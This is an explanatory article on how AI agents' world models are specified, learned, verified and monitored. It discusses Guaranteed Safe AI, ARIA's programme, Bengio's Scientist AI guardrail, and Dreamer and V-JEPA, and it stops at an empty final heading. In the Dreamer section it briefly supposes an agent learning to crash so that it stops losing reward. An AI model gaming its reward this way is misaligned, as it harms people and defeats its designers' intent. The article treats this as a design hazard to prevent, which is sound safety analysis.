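# The life-cycle of world models in AI agents: how they are specified, learned, used, updated and retired

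## What is an agent's world model, and what stages does it pass through?

A world model is the part of an AI agent that predicts how the agent's environment will change, given the present situation and an action. An agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program or a language model that operates a web browser. Many agents predict the result of each available action and take the one whose predicted result scores best. The world model may be a neural network, a set of rules or a piece of code. In an agent that runs on a language model, it may also be a memory of written notes about how a website or a game behaves.

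An agent acts on its world model's predictions, so an error in the model can cause an accident. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, gives a hypothetical example. A robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden behind something else. The robot's internal record loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop.

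The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality can try out alternatives in it, much as an engineer can check a bridge design without building the bridge. Craik added that any such model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. Early AI researchers wrote their models by hand. SHRDLU, which Winograd (1974) described in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, conversed with a user about toy blocks on a table and an arm that moved them. Winograd explained that programs of its generation could handle more of language because they kept to a very narrow domain. Hand-built models did not scale to realistic settings. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) concluded that robots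 should do without them because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot can rely on it by sensing it often enough. Machine learning revived interest in world models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) traces the modern versions to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which joined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts how deep neural networks later made it possible to build up an approximation of an environment through trial and error instead of brittle hand-coded rules. Brooks's objection still largely holds, because a learned model also goes out of date. But sensing shows only the present, and an agent that must compare actions it has not yet taken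 needs some way to predict their results.

### States, actions and predictions

A delivery robot in an office building can reach the mail room by a short corridor with a door or a long corridor without one. The short corridor takes 2 minutes if the door is open and 10 if it is locked. The long corridor always takes 5.

The state is how the environment really is: where the robot stands, and whether the door is open. An observation is the part of the state that the robot's inputs reveal. At the junction of the two corridors its camera shows the junction but not the door. The actions are "take the short corridor" and "take the long corridor". The dynamics are the rules or probabilities by which a state and an action lead to the next state, and the usual way to write them is as a transition probability:

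p(next state | state, action)

The vertical bar means "given". If the robot takes the short corridor, the probability that it is in the mail room two minutes later is 1 given that the door is open and 0 given that it is locked. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) places these probabilities in a standard framework, the partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations, whose probabilities depend on the state, and has to infer the rest of the state from its past observations and actions. The agent's world model is an approximation of the environment's true transition probabilities.

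The robot cannot see the door from the junction. Its model gives the door a 0.9 chance of being open, so the short way costs on average

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 minutes.

A planner is a procedure that compares possible actions by their predicted results. Here it compares 2.8 minutes with 5 and picks the short corridor. If the chance that the door is open is q, the short corridor takes 2q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 8q minutes on average, which equals 5 when q = 0.625. Below 0.625, the planner picks the long corridor instead. The model can therefore be quite inaccurate without changing the robot's behaviour. If the true chance were 0.7 rather than the model's 0.9, the short corridor would take 4.4 minutes on average and still be the right choice. Near 0.625, a small error can make the robot choose the wrong corridor.

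The planner also needs a goal, which is separate from the model. If the robot had to guarantee delivery within 6 minutes, the planner would choose the long corridor, even with the same 0.9 in the model, because one in ten trips by the short route takes 10 minutes.

For longer tasks, the planner needs to predict several steps ahead. It feeds the model's predicted state back in as the starting point for the next action and repeats this to produce a sequence called a rollout. A model that predicts single steps well can still produce a poor rollout, because each prediction inherits the errors of the one before. For this reason, *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats one-step prediction and usable multi-step simulation as separate levels of capability.

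### Policies and simulators

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A policy takes in a situation and returns an action, whereas a world model takes in a situation and an action and returns a predicted next situation. "Always take the short corridor" is a complete policy for the robot, and a good one while the door is usually open, but it has no place to record that the door has a lock.

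In modern systems the boundary between the policy and the world model is less clear. Zhu points out that a policy and a dynamics model are both conditional probabilities that could be derived from a single joint distribution over actions and future observations, so one network can supply both. Wang and colleagues still want to keep the two functions separate to help with diagnosis. Unsafe behaviour can start in the state estimate, the predicted dynamics, the stated goal, the planning or the conversion of a plan into commands, and an engineer who treats the whole network as a policy can no longer see where to intervene.

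A capable enough policy may also contain a world model that nobody built into it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for fully observed environments. If an agent's shortfall from the best possible performance stays within a bound across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, its policy encodes an accurate predictive model, and someone who knows the policy and the goals can extract it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise their actions, although the model that can be extracted from a randomising agent is less accurate.

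It is less clear how much this helps in practice. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions between any two points were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets. It had learned a patchwork of local guesses rather than a consistent street map. The theorem concerns what an outsider could extract from a policy in a fixed environment. It does not show that the agent holds that information in a form it can correct when a street closes.

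A simulator is a mechanism that produces the environment's next state when run. Engineers may build one from physical equations, hand-written rules, recorded data or learned parts, and a learned simulator that predicts the consequences of decisions can count as a world model. But a world model need not reproduce the environment. Craik's favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but gives the height of the tide. The robot's single number for the door is also a small world model. Wang and colleagues note that physics simulators and learned ones rest on different assumptions, which matters for safety. A physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which its equations hold, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises beyond them. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) judges that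 current world models still fall markedly short of a rigorous simulator.

*World Models* (2026), another survey, finds no universally accepted definition of the term "world model". Some researchers apply it to video generators that produce realistic footage without taking actions into account. Zhu includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Wang and colleagues require a world model to predict the consequences of actions. This narrower definition is the useful one for safety questions, because a prediction does harm through the action it leads an agent to take.

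### Three things that can change

Suppose the robot reaches the door and finds it locked. Something in the agent ought to change, but there are three candidates.

One is the state estimate, which is what the agent currently takes the state to be, often as a probability for each possibility. The robot's estimate for "open" was 0.9 at the junction and dropped to 0 at the door. If somebody had come out of the short corridor with a trolley a moment earlier, the estimate would have risen close to 1. These changes happen from moment to moment and concern only this door on this trip.

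Another is the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model of fixed form. The relevant parameter in the robot's model is the share of trips on which the door is open. A single locked door is weak evidence about that share, because a share of 0.9 already implies one locked door in ten trips on average. Thirty locked doors in sixty trips would be a reason to lower it. When the robot has no news of the door, its state estimate takes the parameter's value, so both are 0.9 and easy to confuse.

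The last is the form of the model, meaning which things and relations it can represent. If a porter locks the door at six every evening and nine deliveries in ten happen before six, the figure of 0.9 matches the long-run record exactly but is wrong at every hour, since the true chance is 1 before six and 0 afterwards. Changing the number can't fix this, because the model needs a new variable, the time of day. Adjusting a model means changing its parameters, while revising it means changing its form.

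Agents normally infer states, parameters and structure at different rates. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) describes the common practice, which is to infer states after every observation, parameters after a small batch of observations and structure after a larger batch, because accurate conclusions about structure need the most data. The three processes also depend on one another. According to *Supervised structure learning* (2023), choosing between model forms depends on fitted parameters, and fitting those parameters depends on estimates of the hidden states.

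Chu and colleagues borrow the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between the "hard core" of a theory and the "protective belt" of assumptions around it. Ordinary training mostly adjusts the learned parameters, which correspond to the belt. Errors that persist and show a pattern may call for a change to the core. Chu and colleagues also warn that the source of an error is hard to identify, because the error can shift from one component to another until a diagnostic test isolates the faulty one. The locked door, for example, could be explained by bad luck under a correct model, a parameter that is too high, or a missing variable, and each calls for a different response.

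### From specification to retirement

Over its working life a model passes through seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | In the delivery robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Designers, or a learning procedure they chose, settle what the model can represent | The model gets two corridors, a door and one number for the door |
| Learning | Data set the parameters | Past trips put the number at 0.9 |
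| Testing | People compare predictions with observations they held back | An engineer checks 0.9 against trips outside the training data |
| Use | A planner or a policy draws on the predictions | The robot takes the short corridor |
| Updating | New experience adjusts the parameters | The number falls after many locked doors |
| Revision | The form of the model changes | An engineer adds the time of day |
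| Retirement | The agent stops using the model, or one of its rules, for predictions and plans | Builders remove the door, and the rule about it goes out of use |

The stages do not always follow this order. A revised model has to go through learning and testing again, and some models are never updated. A model can also affect an agent's behavior after it is retired. Besides agents that plan with a model, Wang and colleagues describe agents that learn a policy from experience generated by a model. Such a policy may never use the model after deployment, but it can keep biases it learned from the model, so switching off the model would not remove them.

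Wang and colleagues organise their survey around a loop of six stages. The system gathers data and observations, builds an internal state and a memory from them, predicts what different actions would lead to, compares those outcomes and chooses a plan, carries out the plan, and records the results, which change its later estimates and sometimes the model itself. The loop follows the information behind a decision from the sensors to the action and back, and most of it falls within the table's single stage of use. But the last stage also includes logging, retraining, checks on new versions and rollback (the return to an earlier saved version), which may happen months apart. Testing has no separate stage because they treat evaluation as part of all six. The six-stage loop is better for tracing how one bad prediction caused one accident, while the seven stages make it easier to see who could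 have caught the fault earlier and when.

Both schemes are cycles, because an agent's actions help to determine the data from which its model later learns. Chu and colleagues observe that an agent's own experience improves its model in the regions that matter for its decisions. But the cycle can also preserve a mistake. Suppose the robot repeatedly finds the door locked during building work and lowers its estimate of the chance that the door is open to 0.6. The model now predicts 5.2 minutes for the short corridor, so the robot takes the long one. After the work ends, the door is again open nine times in ten, but the robot no longer goes near it and the estimate stays at 0.6. If the estimate were too high instead, the robot would soon correct it, since it would keep walking up to the door and finding it locked. The low estimate adds an average of 2.2 minutes to every trip, and the log doesn't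 reveal the error because the long corridor takes the 5 minutes the robot predicts.

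## Who decides what the model can represent?

The delivery robot would correct its estimate of 0.6 if somebody sent it down the short corridor a few more times. But no amount of experience can teach it a fact that its model cannot represent. Specification, the first stage of the life-cycle, fixes the model's ontology, which is the set of things, properties and relations it can represent.

Designers have to choose the variables, such as the state of the door, and how finely to describe them. "Open or locked" is coarser than the door's angle in degrees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a more abstract description can make a safety requirement easier to state and check, though the predictions may become less accurate. Designers also choose the time step. If the robot's model jumps from the junction to the mail room in a single two-minute step,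 it can't represent a person who walks out of an office on the way and is gone before the robot arrives. Finally, designers choose which variables may influence which others. For example, a model can include both the time of day and the state of the door without letting the time affect whether the door is locked.

### Four kinds of representation

In the oldest method, people write the rules or physical equations themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues cite such models for simulating epidemics, and for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where engineers know or control the operating environment. People can tell from the written assumptions where such a model stops applying, but the method may not be feasible for an AI system that deals directly with human users, an economy or an ecosystem.

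A designer can instead fix only the kind of thing the model contains, usually objects and their positions in space, and have the model learn the rest from data. OccWorld, a model for autonomous driving, predicts which parts of the three-dimensional space around a car will be occupied. Such models have an obvious way to represent a person behind a door, but Wang and colleagues point out that they depend on detecting and tracking objects, including hidden ones, and can miss rare ones.

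The other two methods use a latent state, a learned internal summary of past observations whose parts need not match human concepts. In one of them, a network compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the images from those numbers. The designer chooses the length of the list and the training objective, and training determines what the numbers represent. It is hard to tell afterwards whether any of them represents a person. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) adds that reconstruction can help where geometry matters but is harmful when a model of limited size uses its capacity on details that are irrelevant to any action.

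The remaining method keeps only what predicts reward, the score that the agent is trying to maximise. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from it onwards. A value-equivalent model need not resemble the environment, so long as planning with it gives the same values as planning with the real dynamics. The historical example is MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. It searched ahead through possible moves like earlier chess programs, but its learned model predicted the reward, the value and the promising moves at each imagined step without reconstructing the board. Leaving out everything else does no harm in chess, because only the result of the game counts, but in an office building many things that are not part of the reward can matter.

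| Representation | What settles the variables | What may be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules or equations | People, one variable at a time | Anything they didn't think of or couldn't describe |
| Objects and positions | People choose the categories, data fill them | Rare or hidden objects |
| Latent state from reconstruction | The training objective and the size of the state | Small details that barely affect the image |
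| Value-equivalent latent state | The reward | Anything that doesn't affect the reward |

Kim places the learned designs on a spectrum from faithful images to task-relevant summaries, and argues that neither end is inherently better and that a state should be judged by whether it is sufficient for its purpose. A state can be sufficient for predicting observations but not for choosing actions, because two situations may look the same over the whole period the model predicts yet require different actions. Kim concludes that the best state for an agent is the one that matches the task. The implications for safety depend heavily on what counts as the task.

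### How an omission becomes a hazard

Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. Two histories may predict the same reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. The robot's door is a simple example.

Suppose the door is unlocked and swings away from the robot, which pushes it open without slowing down. The robot's reward is minus the number of minutes the delivery takes. In history A, the camera saw somebody walk through the door half a minute ago, and that person is still standing behind it. In history B, nobody went through. The door has a three in ten chance of hitting anyone standing behind it, and the robot arrives on time whether or not it does.

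| | History A: person behind the door | History B: nobody there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the short corridor | −2 | −2 |
| Reward for the long corridor | −5 | −5 |
| Chance of hitting someone by the short corridor | 0.3 | 0 |

Value equivalence does not require a model to distinguish A from B. If the model gives them the same latent state z, the planner takes the short corridor in both.

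An engineer might try to repair this later with a hazard detector that reads the latent state and blocks dangerous actions. But the detector receives the same z in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. If somebody is behind the door on 2% of trips, the best answer on average is

0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006.

If the detector blocks any action with a risk above 0.01, it lets the robot through in both cases, including the one where the risk is 0.3. With a limit of 0.005, it blocks both, and every delivery takes five minutes. A model that distinguished the two cases could send the robot the long way only when someone is there. Deliveries would then take 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 5 = 2.06 minutes on average, and the door would hit nobody. Checking the detector's average alone would not reveal the problem, because the average is correct: over many trips, the door hits six people per thousand trips.

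The direct remedy is to train the model to predict danger. Wang and colleagues' general formula for a world model includes a safety cost alongside the reward. A model that has to predict hits is more likely to separate A from B. But somebody must first think of the hazard and record it, and the training data must contain enough cases.

A more general remedy is to keep more information than the present task requires. Kim restates a standard result about belief states, which assign a probability to every possible hidden state. If the belief state is exact, and the dynamics, observation probabilities and rewards are known, it is enough to find the best action under any reward defined on the hidden state. A designer could then add a penalty for hitting people without rebuilding the state. This is a strong argument for a rich representation, but the hidden state must already include people, and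 learned models only approximate an exact belief state.

A model that learns to reconstruct images may not represent a person who appears in them. In the simplest version, every pixel counts equally, so a distant person who fills 1% of the picture matters about as much as a patch of wall the same size. Good predictions of recorded events can also mislead. Suppose the training footage shows human porters who always knock before opening a door when they have seen somebody go in. A model could learn that people behind doors don't get hurt, and then predict the same for a robot that doesn't knock. In Kim's terms, passive prediction does not determine what would happen under a different action. Determining that requires data in which the action varies, or assumptions about causes.

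### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

If hazards can go unnoticed in a latent state, one response is to require a world model that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues go further with Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that combine a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a weaker quantitative guarantee, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

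For the robot, the specification might be that on any trip the chance of a door hitting someone must stay below 1 in 1,000. The designers could not write this down without a variable for people, so Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to be detailed enough to express the specification. Suppose the robot's policy is to take the long corridor whenever its camera has seen someone go through the door and not return. The world model allows a 1 in 500 chance that someone is there whom the camera missed. The verifier can multiply 0.002 by 0.3 and certify a risk of at most 0.0006 per trip. The policy may be an opaque neural network, provided the verifier can establish that it behaves this way.

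Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is too weak for this purpose. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a million safe miles are only limited evidence that a self-driving car will stay safe, because human drivers might drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 2, a learned model generates explicit causal models, and people test whether it assigns enough probability to models that scientists already accept. Human experts fully audit a level 3 model. A level 4 model is a formally verified abstraction of physical laws. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires safety in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a strict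 model of its own hardware and a looser one of the people around it.

The objection they discuss at greatest length is that the world may be too complex for any model to be sufficiently accurate. Part of their answer is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets a specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This requirement is demanding, because with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, the guarantee is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Somebody also has to justify the figure for ε, which is hard when the most likely error is leaving out a variable.

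Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could only be dangerous on a large scale if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate models of the world must then be possible. This shows at most that such a model could exist inside the AI, not that people could read or audit it. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model should instead list things a person might do, and that the verifier should check the specification against every one of them. The robot's designers could assume that somebody may be behind the door on any trip. Only cautious policies would then pass, such as always opening the door slowly. That seems reasonable for a door, but requiring such caution could rule out most useful actions in a more complicated setting.

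Their most general reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer or a regulator can dispute the figure of 1 in 500, which they could not do if it were buried in a network's weights. They add that a readable model may be easier to build than a readable policy, as the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They say that whether this holds outside games is an empirical question.

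The other main objection is that a proof holds only inside its model. If the camera misses people on 1 trip in 100 instead of 1 in 500, the robot's true risk is 0.003 and the certificate doesn't hold, even though the proof contains no error. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken formally verified software systems by compromising physical properties of the hardware, which the model behind the proof didn't cover.

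Their remedy is to monitor the system while it runs and hand over to a trustworthy backup controller when observations contradict the model. Designers can also limit how long a system may run before somebody verifies it again. Monitoring works when a false assumption produces unexpected observations before it causes harm. It would detect a door that is locked too often, but it would not protect the first person the camera missed, because everything would look normal until the door opened.

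### What became of ARIA's programme

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt in these sources to put these ideas into practice. Its first director was David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, then use that demonstration to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers".

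Both aims had changed by late 2026. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had cancelled a planned £18 million grant for machine learning research because frontier models had improved so fast that many of the capabilities in question would probably arrive without ARIA's help. The programme also dropped a second funding call, for applications that control physical processes, because, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

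*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moved the £18 million into software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It made cybersecurity the initial focus and described international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. Ammann cites as a precedent HACMS, an American defence research programme whose formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have historically scaled poorly to larger systems, and the Safeguarded AI programme is betting that AI can change this. Ammann argues that as verification scales up, trust will come to rest on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to audit those.

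The first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026 and offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build verified components, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In early December the programme's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still said the successful teams were to be announced, and it also listed a new rolling call. The theoretical work was further along, with several projects closed and others still active. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended product of this work as a dissertation-length definition of languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and proof certificates. On the applied side, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

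ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and cyber defence is urgent. The new focus also avoids the hardest part of the dispute. People wrote the software and protocols, so a model of how these behave can be small and exact, although a threat model must still specify what an attacker can do. Success there would show that AI makes proofs easy to produce, but it would provide much less evidence about whether anybody can write an adequate model of a building full of people. ARIA still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as its tools mature, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

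### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, has since developed a different answer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and has no goals to pursue in it. One part, the world model, generates theories to explain the data. Another part answers questions by weighing those theories, and both keep track of their uncertainty. The system could assist human scientists, help with research on safer AI, or serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action would cause and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Separating prediction from goals is meant to remove any incentive to distort a prediction, because nothing people do with the answers benefits the predictor. To guard against self-fulfilling forecasts, e.g. of an election, the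 system can predict what would happen in an imagined world where it has no influence. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the idea. It launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies the design more exactly. The variables are now statements in ordinary language that are either true or false, such as "a person is standing behind the door". This changes who chooses the ontology. Designers don't have to list people as a variable in advance, because anyone can ask about anything that a sentence can express.

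The training data distinguish facts from claims. If a porter writes "corridor clear at 5.40" in a log, the system records as fact only that the porter wrote it. Whether the corridor really was clear is a separate statement with its own probability. This is meant to stop the system from imitating what people say, including what they say about their goals. A component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements whose truth is unknown, and the Predictor assigns the probabilities. For the door, the calculation is

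P(hit) = P(person) × P(hit | person) + P(no person) × P(hit | no person) = 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.006.

If someone has just gone through the door, P(person) rises towards 1 and the answer rises towards 0.3. Training penalises the Predictor when its direct answer disagrees with the sum. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that without this consistency, a predictor's answers depend on how the question is broken up.

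Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose chance of causing a given serious harm, even behind its guardrail, is above a set threshold:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They sort all possible Predictors into bands by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is therefore at most R × C. If R were one in a million and C were 100, that would be 1 in 10,000. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The bound is a theorem, but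 only plausibility arguments support the claim that R and C are small, and nobody has measured either for a working system. The procedure that sorts facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements.

Despite the name "safety", the guarantee covers only hidden goals inside the Predictor. It excludes human misuse and agents that people build on top of the Predictor. It also excludes mistakes that come only from a lack of data or computing power, because it measures danger against the best conclusion available from the data, which may itself be wrong. So a Predictor can have a sentence for the person behind the door and still assign it a probability near zero if nothing in its data or the robot's report suggests that anyone is there.

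## How does an agent learn a model from experience?

A model that can represent a person behind the door also needs probabilities. Most modern agents learn these from data, much of which they collect themselves by acting.

The agent learns in a loop. The delivery robot takes the short corridor at ten past nine and finds the door open. It stores this transition, which consists of the situation before, the action, the situation after and the reward, in a replay buffer. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the stored transitions as probable as possible. If the door was open on 54 of 60 trips, a model in which the door is open with probability q gives that record the probability q⁵⁴ × (1 − q)⁶, which is largest at q = 54/60 = 0.9. A neural network may have billions of parameters instead of one, and the procedure changes them in many small steps, but the aim is the same.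 Next the agent improves its policy, using the stored trips, rollouts from the model, or both. Then it acts again and adds the new trips to the buffer.

Rollouts are attractive because a computer can generate thousands of imagined trips in the time a real one takes, which is at least two minutes. Sutton's Dyna uses each real transition to improve the policy directly and to improve the model. It then improves the policy further on transitions that the model generates, but the policy also learns the model's errors.

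David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) applied this idea to camera-like images. Their agent has an encoder that compresses each image, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) that forecasts the next compressed image, and a controller that picks actions. The controller trains on the forecaster's rollouts instead of real images. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the first to make this approach succeed at scale on pixels. The toolkit was new, but the design goes back to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber.

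### The Dreamer agents

Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents train the encoder and the forecaster together. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation. Its world model has six parts, which run at every time step.

| Part | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence model | Previous memory, code and action | New memory, h |
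| Dynamics predictor | h | A guess at the new code, before the image arrives |
| Encoder | h and the new image | The corrected code, z |
| Reward head | h and z | Predicted reward |
| Continuation head | h and z | Whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | h and z | A reconstruction of the image |

The memory h and the code z together form the latent state. Suppose the code has only two values, "open door ahead" and "locked door ahead". Real codes have many more, and training determines what they mean. As the robot drives down the short corridor, the dynamics predictor gives "open" a probability of 0.9. Then the camera shows a locked door, and the encoder changes the code to "locked". During a rollout there is no camera image, so the model continues from its own prediction.

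Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred penalises errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the continuation. The other two terms measure the gap between the guess and the corrected code. L_dyn trains the predictor to make guesses closer to the codes, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to guess.

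The gap is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the encoder is certain, the gap equals −ln p, where p is the probability the guess assigned to the correct code. An open door gives a gap of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and a locked one gives −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Dreamer ignores any gap below 1, which corresponds here to a probability of about 0.37. Without this threshold, the network might shrink the gap by giving every image the same code, which would be easy to predict but useless.

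L_rep matters for safety because it encourages the encoder to leave out whatever is hard to predict. This is sensible for flickering leaves, but the encoder could also leave out a person who steps unexpectedly out of an office. The decoder counteracts this because it has to reconstruct the person, and L_rep's weight of 0.1 keeps its effect small.

The policy, which Hafner and colleagues call the actor, learns from rollouts of 16 steps that start from stored situations. A further network, the critic, estimates the value of each imagined state. The score of a step is

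R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much the score relies on the rest of the rollout instead of the critic. The discount γ = 0.997 makes later rewards count slightly less. The continuation c is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. Training makes an action more likely if its score is higher than the critic's estimate, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring.

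When c is 0, later rewards don't count. In a game where the actor could still win points, it therefore learns to avoid dying. The delivery robot's rewards are all negative, because it loses a point for every minute. If a collision ended the trip, crashing would stop the robot from losing more points, so the designers would have to add a penalty to keep it from learning to crash.

In the real environment, Dreamer takes its actions straight from the actor without looking ahead, so the model influences behaviour only through training.

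The third generation of Dreamer used one fixed configuration to outperform specialised methods on more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human recordings. It learned by playing, which is harmless in a game, but Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) point out in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that letting a partly trained agent practise on a physical robot is often unsafe. Their newest version, Dreamer 4, learns only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

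Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent memory with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that processes the last 9.6 seconds of video. The model first learns to predict video, then the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. In the third and final phase, the policy practises inside the model, whose main network stays fixed. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Without the final phase it did worse, especially on the later steps. The result shows that a policy can improve on its recordings without interacting with the environment, though the agent is still far from finding diamonds reliably.

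Half of the recordings in the mixture showed players succeeding at a task. Hafner and colleagues used these to train the policy but not the dynamics, because they would have made the model's predictions optimistic. For example, a model trained mostly on recordings of players finding iron will predict that digging finds iron.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

Dreamer's latent state is trained so that a decoder can reconstruct the image from it, so it tends to record whatever fills the picture, including the pattern of the carpet. Joint-embedding models have no decoder. The best-known is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. During training, an encoder turns the visible parts of a video into features, which are lists of numbers, and a predictor estimates the features of the hidden parts. The target features come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that processes the whole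 video. The features can leave out the carpet's pattern if it doesn't help with prediction.

DAIR.AI's summary *V-JEPA 2* reports that the model was trained first on more than a million hours of internet video and images without any record of actions, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. To plan, a robot can encode a picture of its goal and search for actions whose predicted features are close to those of the picture. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) reports that robots can plan this way with unfamiliar objects in new environments. The features also capture some physics. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares an earlier V-JEPA, which shows "surprise" when a video contradicts what it has learned, with infants who are surprised when a board passes through the place where a glass should be.

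Dreamer 4 also needs few recordings of actions. Trained with the players' actions for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85% of the benefit of having all of them by one measure of image accuracy and 100% by another. What it learned about the controls also carried over to parts of *Minecraft* for which it had video but no actions. Those parts look very different, but the controls work the same way there, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the model would do where the same action has a different effect.

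Both lines of work have newer examples. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) applies the training loss to the visible parts of a video as well as the hidden ones, which gives more detailed features. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language by predicting the features of a text instead of its words. Zenke Lab's *New paper* introduces Dreamer-CDP, a version of Dreamer that doesn't reconstruct images, and reports that earlier attempts of this kind had consistently done worse on hard benchmarks. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that still generates images, which takes instructions in ordinary language and predicts video of robots and vehicles.

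An advantage of predicting images is that people can check them. Hafner and colleagues had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's predicted world, and the player completed 14. In a rival model, large structures appeared after the player had placed a few blocks. People can't check V-JEPA 2's predictions this way without first training another model to turn them into images. But a convincing image can still be wrong. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that builds a scene from photographs and fills in what they do not show. Given one photograph of a garden, it reproduced the garden and invented the surroundings, including a house. This is useful for a film-maker, but a robot that needs to know whether somebody is behind a door would be better served by a model that marks the space as unknown than by one that generates a plausible empty corridor.

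### Language models as world models

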